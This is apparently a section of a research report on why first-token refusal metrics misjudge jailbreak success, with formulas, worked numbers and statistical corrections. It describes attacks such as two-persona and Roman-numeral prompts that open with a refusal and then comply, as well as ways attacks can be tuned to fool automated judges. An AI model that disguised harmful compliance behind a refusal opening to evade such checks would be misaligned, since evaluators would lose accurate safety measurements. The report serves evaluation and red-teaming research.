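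An answer worded in general terms can still be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether models adjust their help as the apparent intent of a request changes while the task stays the same. Models sometimes gave abstract but unsafe answers, and small changes in wording could reverse their behaviour. A judge therefore has to assess the content of a partial answer, even if the model calls it general.

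First-token metrics rely on refusals and compliant answers starting differently, and partial help removes much of that contrast. A reply that starts with "I" can be a flat refusal, a well-judged partial answer, or a partial answer that reveals too much. These replies differ in their level of detail, which the model determines many tokens later.

### How often it happens

There are only a few figures on how common refusals followed by compliance are, and none of them measures exactly this pattern.

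In Jordan's results for GPT-5 mini, the phrase check's refusal rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the judges'. If both rates cover the same replies, at least 11.9% of all replies opened with a refusal phrase but were not refusals according to the judges. That is more than a third of the replies that opened with such a phrase. But these were replies to plain requests, and an answer that follows a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful.

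The closest figure for jailbreaks comes from the Qwen model in *Depth, Not Breadth*. Successful jailbreaks made up 1.77% of its replies, and those with an early refusal phrase made up about 0.55%. So about 31% of the successful jailbreaks contained such a phrase, well above the minimum of 13% that follows from the number of refusal phrases alone.

That 31% is a rough estimate of refusals followed by compliance. The phrase search could count a phrase that a character speaks or that declines only part of the request, and it could miss refusals with unusual wording. The figure also applies to only one model under one attack and one defence.

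Other studies' counts cover different things. Kumar and Ahuja count shared first words, which include numerals and offers of help but exclude any refusal that starts with a different word from the original. The 4% of results that Li and colleagues classed as partially compliant can include replies in which the model never declined. Howard and colleagues labelled the structure of responses that judges had already classified as refusals, so their sample would exclude most refusals followed by compliance.

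Two-persona prompts should produce refusals followed by harmful content more often than most jailbreaks, because they give the model one place to refuse and another to answer, but there appears to be no count for these prompts. Researchers who already have a refusal score and a safety score for each response could get a first estimate by listing, for each type of jailbreak, the responses that contain a refusal phrase and are rated unsafe. Someone would then have to read those responses and remove the ones that quote a refusal or refuse only part of the request.

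## Responses that open with reasoning or a required format

A first-token refusal metric relies on the first token being part of the model's answer. This was true even of the reply that began with a Roman numeral, because "I." opened the poem that the prompt had asked for. But a reasoning model starts with its reasoning, and a prompt that requires a fixed format can determine the first token in advance. In these cases the metric still returns a number, but it may be unrelated to refusal.

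### The first token of a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or trace, before its answer and separates the two with control tokens. Depending on the chat template, the first token it generates is either the marker that opens the trace, which is the same for every prompt, or the first word of the trace, which hardly varies. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many replies to harmful requests from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning traces. The vast majority of replies opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse.

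In the last layer of the Llama-based model, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45. "I" came third, with a probability that rounds to 0.00, so its probability was below 0.005 and its log-odds would be below −5.29. A metric with "I" as its refusal token and a log-odds cut-off of zero would therefore count none of this model's responses as refusals.

Top-token match gives the opposite error. If "Okay" is the most probable first token after both the original prompt and the jailbreak prompt, the two match, and LOCA's rule counts the jailbreak as refused before LOCA has changed anything. If every response began with a thinking marker, every pair would match. Kumar and Ahuja's models include Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers. For such a model, their comparison makes sense only if reasoning is turned off or the tokens are compared at a later position.

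The first token can still influence the response. When Yang and colleagues forced the trace to begin with the word "Safety", the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based one. Longer phrases did not work consistently better. A token with this much influence can still be useless as a measurement, because the model almost never changes it by itself.

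### The hidden state at the same position

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested how well the first thinking token predicts whether a model will refuse. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 6,750 benign prompts of the sort that models tend to refuse by mistake. Four classifiers judged only the final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three of them labeled it one. Ri and colleagues then trained two kinds of predictor for this label. One used the text of the first thinking token, and the other used the hidden state at that position (the activations in the model's last layer).

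They compared the predictors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random refusal scores higher than a random answer, with ties counting as half. Suppose a predictor gives three refusals scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The refusal scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If every trace opens with "Okay", a predictor that uses only this word gives every reply the same score. Every pair is then a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

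| Model | AUROC from the token's text | AUROC from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.499 | 0.971 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.500 | 0.949 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.515 | 0.897 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.601 | 0.939 |

The hidden state that produces the first token can indicate whether the model will refuse, even when the token doesn't. The state consists of thousands of numbers, and the token is a single choice based on them. Two states can both lead to "Okay" and still differ in ways that predict a refusal.

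The figures in the table combine harmful and benign prompts, which makes the task easier because a predictor can earn much of its score by telling the two apart. Ri and colleagues also give a range of 0.84 to 0.95, apparently for the two groups separately, which is still far above chance.

This test differs from a real first-token metric because the text predictor had only the token that the model wrote. The metrics in this report mostly use probabilities, which the model calculates from its last-layer state. Those probabilities may retain some of the signal. If "I" had a probability of 0.004 after one prompt and 0.00001 after another, the log-odds would be about −5.5 and −11.5. They could rank the two prompts correctly, although both are far below the usual cut-off. The text predictor can't be used to test whether such small probabilities rank prompts reliably.

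Ri and colleagues also trained predictors at 20 positions along the prompt. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, just before the model starts to write. Yang and colleagues' main finding is that the refusal signal collapses at the first generated token, but both results can be true. Yang and colleagues measured the signal's average strength, along directions taken from related models that don't reason. That average can fall for all replies while eventual refusals still differ from eventual answers, and a predictor trained at that position needs only the difference.

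### How much the trace decides

If the outcome is predictable before the reasoning starts, the reasoning may not matter much. Ri and colleagues support this with another experiment, in which they sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one off after 20% of its length, and generated eight final answers from each cut trace. They scored each cut trace as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among its eight answers. The score is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model. If all the cut traces were alike, a score of 0.2 would mean about 95% agreement.

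Yamaguchi and colleagues reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five traces and then five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the standard deviation among answers that share a trace:

| Model | Average spread, same prompt | Average spread, same prompt and trace |
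|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halved the spread in the distilled models and almost removed it in GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that models do not make the decision solely before the trace begins.

The two sets of numbers are compatible because an AUROC compares replies to different prompts, while the spread compares replies to the same prompt. For example, a model might always refuse 35 of 100 prompts, always answer another 35, and have an even chance of refusing each of the other 30, depending entirely on the trace. A predictor using only these probabilities would have an AUROC of 0.955. The average spread would be 0.15, and it would drop to zero once the trace was fixed.

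Researchers still disagree about what the reasoning does. Ri and colleagues think it largely continues a course set early on. Yamaguchi and colleagues' evidence partly supports this view for the distilled Llama model. On prompts where the trace decided the outcome, the first sentence often settled it, well within the first 20% of the trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. However, they examined only 32 such prompts per model, chosen because different traces led to different outcomes, and the low average spread suggests that such prompts are rare for GPT-OSS-20B. It seems most likely that the trace changes little for the typical prompt but a great deal when the outcome could go either way.

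Traces that start with the same token can also lead to very different outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues started the distilled Llama model's trace with different sentences after a request for help with identity theft, and generated 15 replies from each. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the trace began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might", 0.07 when it began "Okay, so I came across this really concerning question", and 0.00 when it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to". Reading a few words further doesn't fix the metric, because the first word that differs between the highest- and lowest-scoring traces is "I'm" in one and "someone" in the other, neither of which is a refusal.

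### The first token after the reasoning

An obvious fix is to skip the reasoning trace and score the first token of the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues print a refusal by GPT-OSS-20B that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which is the kind of opening the metric is designed to detect.

The repair gives up most of the speed, though. Someone has to generate the trace first, and Ri and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens for it. The result also depends on which trace the model happened to write. If r stands for a trace, the probability that the answer to prompt x opens with "I" is

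P("I" opens the answer | x) = Σ p(r | x) p("I" | x, r), summed over all traces r

A researcher can't list every possible trace, so they have to sample some and average the probabilities. If "I" has a probability of 0.98 after half the traces and 0.02 after the rest, the correct value is 0.50, and an estimate from any single trace will be off by 0.48. One trace would usually be enough for GPT-OSS-20B, whose outcomes vary little between traces, but the distilled models would need several.

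Placing an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn avoids the work of generating a reasoning trace. Epifantsev and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking disabled this way. This is a legitimate way to study the model without reasoning, but the result doesn't carry over to the model with reasoning. When Ri and colleagues compared the two modes, with 32 replies per prompt in each, the majority verdict changed for up to 30% of the prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Three of the models tended to comply more when they reasoned, so testing them with an empty trace would make them look safer than they are with reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more when it reasoned.

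The exact position of the measurement also matters. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor of refusal on hidden states and applied it along the whole reasoning trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose and stayed high, then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, as the model closed its trace. Better aligned models showed little or no fall. A measurement taken just before the closing marker could therefore indicate a refusal that the model never gives. The first token of the answer comes after the fall, so measuring there avoids this problem.

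Even at the right position, the metric has all the weaknesses it has with ordinary chat models. The answer may open with a numeral or an offer of help, or the model may decline and then let a persona comply. Refusals may also open with words outside the refusal token set. Yamaguchi and colleagues print an answer by the distilled Llama model that scored 0.00 and opens with "The question about". A set containing only "I" would miss it. A hedged answer by Qwen3-8B opens with a disclaimer in bold type, so its first token is probably a formatting mark. Before relying on the repair, a researcher would have to measure again, at the new position, how often refusals and other answers open with the chosen tokens.

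### Answer letters and written answers

Researchers encountered a version of this problem in multiple-choice tests before reasoning models were common. They usually took the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared that letter with the option the model chose in its written reply. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama-2-7b-Chat, 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 9.0% for Mixtral.

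The mismatch arises because the method ranks only the answer letters, however improbable they are. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "C" 0.04 and "A" 0.02. The method records C, even if the model would have written "Sure! The answer is A." The method can also miss refusals. Llama-2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but the method still recorded an answer to each one.

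Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, also tried reading a later token. Their Llama 2 models always began replies with a space, and Gemma-7B usually repeated "Answer:" before the letter, so they used the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the results slightly more stable when they altered the questions, but still less stable than the written answers. The similar repair in reasoning models could also fall short, since a better position helps only when the replies follow the expected pattern.

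### A format that suppresses refusal

In *My Answer is C*, stricter format instructions generally reduced both refusals and mismatches. The effect was much stronger when Epifantsev and colleagues asked for only a letter, and refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama-3.1-8B had refused in most of its open-ended replies. They counted a reply as refused whenever its most probable first token was anything other than A, B, C or D. If anything, that rule should overcount refusals, so it can't explain why there were so few.

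An experiment to find the cause varied the prompt for 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. With just the question and its options, "I" had a probability of about 0.5 as the first token. Adding a sentence that announced a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The effect was the same for three different wordings, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

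A required format can also hide a refusal without preventing it. If a prompt asks for a reply in JSON, a data format whose objects start with a curly bracket, a refusal and a harmful answer can both start with that bracket. The metric then fails, even though the model may behave exactly as before. The letter instruction, by contrast, changes the model's behaviour. The whole reply is one letter, so the first token is the complete response, and the metric correctly shows that the model has not refused.

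Llama's activations support the same conclusion. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction. For questions that the model mostly refused, it was 0.11–0.12 in open form but only 0.035–0.038 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts. They then disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of "I" rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, and that of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the recovery was small, and refusal did not return in Qwen3-8B.

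A low refusal rate in this format does not show how the model behaves in open conversation. Picking the right letter also gives a user much less than a written explanation would, so the result is not an attack success rate either. The yes-or-no question that Long and colleagues use is just as restrictive, but one of its two digits stands for refusal. The multiple-choice test that Epifantsev and colleagues use has no option for declining, though such a test could include one.

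## How the errors change refusal rates and attack success rates

Errors on individual responses would do little harm to a refusal rate or an attack success rate if they cancelled out. To see when they don't, suppose that every response is either a success for the attacker or a refusal, and that the researcher counts as refusals exactly those responses that open with a refusal token. Let

- q be the true attack success rate,
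- a the share of successes that open with a refusal token, and
- b the share of refusals that do not.

The researcher then counts q(1 − a) real successes, plus (1 − q)b refusals that look like successes. The measured success rate is

m = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

and the measured refusal rate is 1 − m. In terms of the earlier formula for plain prompts, a is f and b is 1 − s, but both now describe replies to jailbreak prompts.

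The table applies the formula to three invented attacks, with b at 0.005 throughout. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Attack | True success rate q | Successes that open like refusals, a | Measured success rate m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.363 |
| Two personas | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.043 |
| Misspelling | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.151 |

Persuasion and the two-personas attack succeed equally often, but persuasion's measured success rate is more than eight times as high. Misspelling succeeds less than half as often as the two-personas attack, yet its measured rate is three and a half times as high, so the metric ranks them in the wrong order. Any attack with misspelling's error rates and a true success rate above about 3.9% would have a higher measured rate than the two-personas attack.

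The two errors shift the measured success rate in opposite directions and cancel when the true rate q equals b / (a + b). The metric overstates success below that point and understates it above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same point for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. At the error rates Epifantsev and colleagues found on plain questions, the errors cancel at a true success rate of about 23% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-8B refused every request, its measured attack success rate would still be 5.6%, because that share of its refusals opens with a token the metric doesn't count as a refusal.

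A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different attack success rates for them when the true rates are the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

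### Why a low average is not enough

Kumar and Ahuja defend the first-token proxy partly by arguing that shared first words are rare, at 10.0% of successful pairs for Llama. If a were 10% for every jailbreak method, the metric would shrink all the success rates by about the same factor and keep their order, so comparisons between methods would be fairly safe.

But a can also average 10% when it varies widely between methods. Suppose twenty methods produce equal numbers of successes, and a is 1.1% for eighteen of them and 90% for the other two, which still averages 10%. Comparisons among the eighteen are almost unaffected, but comparing one of them with one of the other two gives a ratio that is wrong by a factor of about ten. Kumar and Ahuja's breakdown by method looks much more like this than like a uniform 10%, so the low average is reassuring about a total over all methods but is little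 help in judging a ranking of them.

### Several attempts, and replies that are neither

The formula describes single responses. Some studies count a request as broken if at least one of K attempts succeeds, so the chance of counting a refusal as a success at least once grows with every attempt. If the attempts are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − b)ᴷ for a model that always refuses, or 39% when b is 0.5% and K is 100. Missed successes matter less in these studies because the metric has to detect only one successful reply per request, and a reply with a different opening may be detected even if others are missed. This doesn't help when the prompt forces the same opening every time.

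Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap with phrase matching. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 plainly worded harmful requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. Every request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase, so the attack success rate by phrase matching was 100%. The rate was 50% with a model as the judge and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Some of the replies without a listed phrase were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

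Such replies are neither refusals nor successes, so the two-way formula has no place for them. If r is the share of refusals, n the share of replies that are neither, and c the share of those that open without a refusal token, the measured rate becomes

m = q(1 − a) + r b + n c

The last term can dominate. In the same study, attacks that translate requests into less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% by the model judge's count, the lowest. The judge could be wrong too, but many of these replies only translated the request back into English. A first-token metric would probably also count such replies as successes, because a reply that restates a request for a letter is likely to open with "A" or "Write".

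### Correcting the measured rate

If a and b are known, the two-way formula can be solved for the true rate:

q = (m − b) / (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In their terms, 1 − a is the test's sensitivity and 1 − b is its specificity. For the two-persona attack, the correction gives (0.043 − 0.005) / 0.095 = 0.40, which is the true rate.

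The denominator, 1 − a − b, measures how much information the first token carries. It is 1 for a perfect metric and 0 when successes and refusals are equally likely to open with a refusal token, in which case no correction is possible. It is also 0 for the reasoning models that open every trace with "Okay", where a is 0 and b is 1, and for a jailbreak prompt that makes every reply begin with "I".

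Long before the denominator reaches 0, sampling error becomes a problem. With n responses, and with a and b known exactly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[m(1 − m) / n] / (1 − a − b)

For the two-persona attack, the correction divides by 0.095, which multiplies the sampling error by 10.5. With 500 responses, the corrected rate is 40%, plus or minus 19 percentage points. The persuasion attack has the same true rate, but its margin is less than 5 points. Matching that margin would take about 7,900 responses to the two-persona prompt.

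Reading the replies is much more efficient here. If a careful reader labels each response correctly, about 26 complete responses give the same precision as 500 corrected first-token scores. The first-token metric takes less computation per response, but it requires so many more responses that the saving disappears.

In practice nobody knows a and b exactly. A researcher has to estimate them from responses with trusted labels, which adds two more sources of error:

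variance = [m(1 − m)/n + q² a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − q)² b(1 − b)/n₀] / (1 − a − b)²

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled successes and refusals. With 100 of each, the margin for the two-persona attack widens from 19 to about 32 points. (These margins use a normal approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen built on it performs poorly, so the true uncertainty may differ somewhat.)

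*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which this problem affects even a good test. Twelve of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without the infection.

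### Corrections for model judges

Researchers have recently begun to apply the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that accounts for errors in both the test data and the labelled data, and they choose how many examples of each kind to label so that the interval is as short as possible. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that approves 30% of answers, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited test data. For the two-persona attack, the variance formula gives roughly 5,500 labelled examples, but estimating the rate directly from about 370 labelled responses, without the metric, would be just as precise.

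The correction works best when the judge is already good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge that labels pairs from different reviewers as similar or not. The judge's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so the correction's denominator was 0.839, well above zero. Even so, the correction relied on the assumption that the error rates in 164 labelled pairs held for all 65,704.

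The correction has failed in other uses. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge flagged no defects while human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the correction can only rescale the rate the judge reports, it estimated a defect rate of zero or less. A jailbreak whose successful responses all begin with "I" would cause the same failure.

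If a researcher corrected the misspelling attack's success rate with the two-persona attack's error rates, the result would be 154%, which is impossible. Most wrong error rates give a plausible result, so the mistake is harder to notice.

A simpler correction multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of apparent successes that are real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adjusts attack success rates this way, using human labels for responses that an automatic judge flagged as harmful. This removes false successes but can't restore missed ones, because nobody reads the responses that the judge passed as safe. Skipping those responses saves labeling effort, which is sensible if the main concern is exaggerated success. For the two-persona attack, however, 93% of the apparent successes are real, so the correction would only change 4.3% to 4.0% and would not recover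 the 36 missing points.

### Separate error rates for each model, attack and defence

Lee and colleagues show that a and b can be measured once and reused, even when the labelled set and the test set contain different proportions of good and bad answers, as long as the error rates themselves stay the same. For a first-token metric, this means a and b must depend only on whether a response is a success or a refusal. Jailbreak prompts tend to violate this condition because many of them dictate the form of the reply.

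Reusing the rates can also give false confidence, because a statistical correction can make results look more reliable while leaving the attacks in the wrong order. If a researcher applies the same a and b to two attacks, the correction subtracts the same number from both measured rates and divides both by the same number, so the order can't change. With the average a of 10% for the invented attacks, the corrected rates are 4% for two personas and 16% for misspelling, which is still the wrong order.

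Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real data from a judge that graded two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. With shared error rates, the correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49.3 to 19.4 points behind. With separate error rates, the estimate was close to zero, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The denominator for the first model was only 0.094, almost the same as for the invented two-persona attack.

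Fiedler got better results with a method called PPI++. It starts from the success rate in a small sample with human labels, and adjusts it by how much the automatic score differs between that sample and the full data. It gives the adjustment less weight when the automatic score is less accurate. In the biology example, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, at 14.9 points. For a first-token metric with a high a, it would rely almost entirely on the human labels, which seems right.

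The error rates can vary along several lines at once:

- **Between models.** On plain questions, b was 0.5% for Llama and 5.6% for Qwen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* also cites a report that Claude 2.1 had its own way of responding safely, which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook for harmful content. Such mistakes were rare with other models.
- **Between attacks.** A prompt with Roman numerals or a first-person narrator can raise a sharply, and the same prompt with small changes may not.
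- **Before and after a defence.** A defence can change how replies begin as well as whether the model complies.

First-token metrics can make a defence look better or worse than it is. Consider two hypothetical defences against the persuasion attack, which has a true success rate of 40% and a measured rate of 36.3%. The first makes the model acknowledge the request in the first person before it answers. The true success rate stays at 40%, but a, the share of successes counted as refusals, rises from 0.10 to 0.60, and the measured rate falls to 16.3%. The defence appears to prevent more than half of the successes when it prevents none. The second trains the model to refuse even after it has started to comply. The true success rate falls to 10%, but b, the share of refusals counted as successes, rises to 0.30 because many refusals now open with "Sure". The measured rate is 36.0%, almost unchanged,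 although the defence prevents three quarters of the successes.

To estimate a, someone has to read responses that the metric counts as refusals. A researcher who checks only the responses it counts as successes will find no missed successes and may conclude that a is zero. Successes are also scarce when a model is well defended. If 50 labelled successes include none with a refusal opening, a could still be as high as about 6%.

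### When the metric is also the target

The errors get worse when a researcher or a program uses the metric to choose an intervention as well as to measure responses, because the selection favours any intervention that changes the first token, even if it leaves the harmful content in place.

Suppose an intervention acts on 100 successful jailbreaks, none of which opens with a refusal token. Afterwards, 60 replies open with "I", which the metric counts as a refusal token, but only 20 of those are refusals and the other 40 go on to give the harmful content. The first-token refusal rate is 60%, while the true rate is 20%. In the formula, q fell only from 1 to 0.80, while a rose from 0 to 0.50. An estimate of a from before the intervention would not correct the measured rate, because the intervention changed a.

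LOCA carries this risk because its objective rewards any change that makes "I" more likely. Arditi and colleagues face less of it in their search for a refusal direction, because they compare far fewer candidates on plain prompts and then evaluate the chosen direction on generated text.

Attacks can also exploit the metric used to score them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes attacks that use a judge's scores to improve the prompt from attacks that try many variations. Best-of-N, an attack of the second kind, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a judge that rarely mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one is likely to do so at least once. An attack tuned against a first-token metric would look for prompts that suppress "I", and might find one that makes the model refuse in German, which the metric would count as a success.

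The remedy is to guide the search with one measure and report the result with another. The reported measure has to be based on the part of the response that the search could leave unchanged, so a different first-token score would not be enough.

### How filtering biases a test set

A first-token metric can affect results even when it isn't reported, because researchers also use it to choose which prompts to study. Suppose someone builds a collection of successful jailbreaks by making 1,000 attempts with each of the three invented attacks and keeping the responses that don't open with a refusal token.

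| Attack | Real successes | Successes kept | Refusals kept by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 400 | 360 | 3 |
| Two personas | 400 | 40 | 3 |
| Misspelling | 150 | 147 | 4 |

Real successes make up 98% of the filtered collection, but filtering reduced the two-persona attack's share of successes from 42% to 7%. Researchers studying this collection would conclude that jailbreaks rarely involve an initial refusal. They would also find that the first-token metric makes no errors on successful jailbreaks, because the filter had already removed every success that the metric misclassifies.

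Of the 957 two-persona responses that open with a refusal token, 360 contain the harmful content. A researcher who used the first token to collect examples of refusal, for instance to compute a refusal direction, would mislabel 38% of them.

Kumar and Ahuja avoided this by selecting their pairs with the HarmBench judge, so their data still contained shared first words to count.

On plain prompts the bias is smaller and harder to notice. A filter like that of Arditi and colleagues, but applied to the sampled first token, would discard about one refusal in 200 for Llama and one in 18 for Qwen at the rates Epifantsev and colleagues measured. It would discard the refusals least like the standard phrase, so the remaining ones would look more uniform than the model's refusals are.

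### Which conclusions survive

Large measured differences on plain prompts within one model are fairly reliable. If the error rates a and b stay fixed, the measured difference between two conditions is the true difference times 1 − a − b. With the plain-prompt error rates, a true difference of 60 points would appear as 58.7 points for Llama and 56.2 for Qwen. An intervention could still change how responses open, but to produce a difference that large without a true difference, it would have to change the openings of 60% of the responses, and anyone who read a few dozen would notice.

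A crude measure can also capture broad patterns across many models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared attack success rates from phrase matching with those from a model judge for 79 models. The correlation was 0.86, and the rank correlation was 0.87. All the models received prompts from the same set of attacks, which removes one major source of unequal error. The correlation still leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, so it doesn't justify ranking two models with similar scores.

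High and low success rates also differ in how far they can be trusted. Whatever the value of a, the two-way formula implies that

q ≥ (m − b) / (1 − b)

If b is 0.5% and the measured success rate is 80%, the true rate is at least 79.9%. A high measured rate is therefore good evidence that the model isn't refusing, although some of the replies may be useless. Researchers can't set a similar upper limit without knowing a. With the same b, a measured rate of 4.3% fits a true rate of 3.8% if no successes open like refusals, and 40% if nine in ten do. A low rate on a first-token metric therefore doesn't show that a jailbreak fails. Researchers also can't use the metric to rank jailbreak methods or show that a defence works unless someone has measured a and b for each condition being compared.

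## Measures that read more than the first token

To find out how often a first-token metric is wrong, a researcher has to compare it with a measure that uses more information. These measures differ in the resources they require and the errors they correct.

| Measure | What it uses | Cost per response | Separates "I cannot" from "I can" | Detects compliance after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
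| First N tokens | the opening or its probabilities | one pass, or N generation steps | usually | only within N tokens |
| Token probabilities throughout | scores of listed tokens at every step | full response | partly | in principle |
| Phrase matching | the full text | full response | yes | no |
| Judge | the full text | full response and a judge's verdict | yes | if the judge is good |
| Phrases, then a judge | the full text | full response, and a verdict for some | yes | usually |
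| Activations before the reply | the model's internal state | one pass | often | no |

### The first several tokens

A researcher can follow Kumar and Ahuja's proposal to compare several tokens without generating any text. The researcher appends the opening of the original refusal, r₁, r₂, …, to both prompts and adds up the divergences:

D_N = Σ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ), summed over t = 1 to N

Here Pₜ and Qₜ are the next-token distributions after the original and the jailbreak prompt, each followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the refusal. The model processes all the appended tokens in one pass, so the measure takes little more compute than a first-token metric and remains differentiable.

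This would fix many cases where the refusal and the jailbroken answer share a first token. Suppose the refusal begins "I cannot" and the jailbreak prompt asks for Roman numerals. After "I", the model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.90 under the original prompt but 0.01 under the jailbreak prompt, where a full stop is far more likely. The second position then adds at least 3.8 nats to the divergence, even if the first adds nothing, so LOCA again has a divergence to optimise.

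Increasing N further has limited benefit because once the text includes "I cannot fulfill", both prompts make the rest of the refusal likely, even if the jailbreak prompt would never have led to that text. If the researcher averages over positions instead of summing, the 3.8 nats become 1.9 with two tokens and 0.19 with twenty.

A researcher can instead generate a window of N tokens and examine them. In the developer-mode reply that Kumar and Ahuja print, the refusal runs for 14 words before the persona's label, so a window of about 20 tokens would reach the start of the persona's answer. In their Roman numeral example, a whole poem comes before the harmful answer. A window long enough for one jailbreak can be far too short for another, and the researcher can't know the right length without reading some complete replies.

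### Token probabilities along the response

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, track the balance between refusal and compliance at every step of the response. They call the method temporal logit observability. It uses the tokens that make up 26 refusal phrases, such as "I can't" and "illegal", and 21 compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". At step t, the score is

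Sₜ = (mean of the ten highest compliance logits) − (mean of the ten highest refusal logits)

A positive score means the compliance mean is higher. The subtraction matters because the two means rise and fall together (correlation 0.979), mostly for reasons unrelated to safety.

Park and colleagues tested four models against three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful prompts for each of the 12 combinations. They labeled the 720 responses with Llama Guard 3 and measured how well several summaries of the score separated successful from failed jailbreaks. They also report the AUROC for each combination. The last column averages those values, and the first row uses the same distribution as a first-token metric.

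| Summary | AUROC, all responses pooled | AUROC, average of 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Mean over the first five steps | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Mean over the whole response | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| First step at which refusal is ahead | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Refusal keywords in the text | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The first step at which refusal is ahead scores best in the pooled figures, but a summary can score well there partly by distinguishing combinations where jailbreaks usually work from those where they usually fail. Within combinations, this summary does slightly worse than keywords, and the mean over the whole response does best. Reading past the first token seems to help a little. The averages are also noisy, since three of the combinations had five or fewer successes. For Qwen with automatically optimised suffixes, every summary was close to chance.

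A negative score doesn't always indicate a refusal. In one of the paper's examples, the score first turned negative at step 5 in a failed jailbreak and at step 42 in a successful one. The refusal list contains words such as "dangerous" and "rules", which can also appear in a harmful answer with warnings. It also contains the pieces of "I can't", so "I" remains ambiguous.

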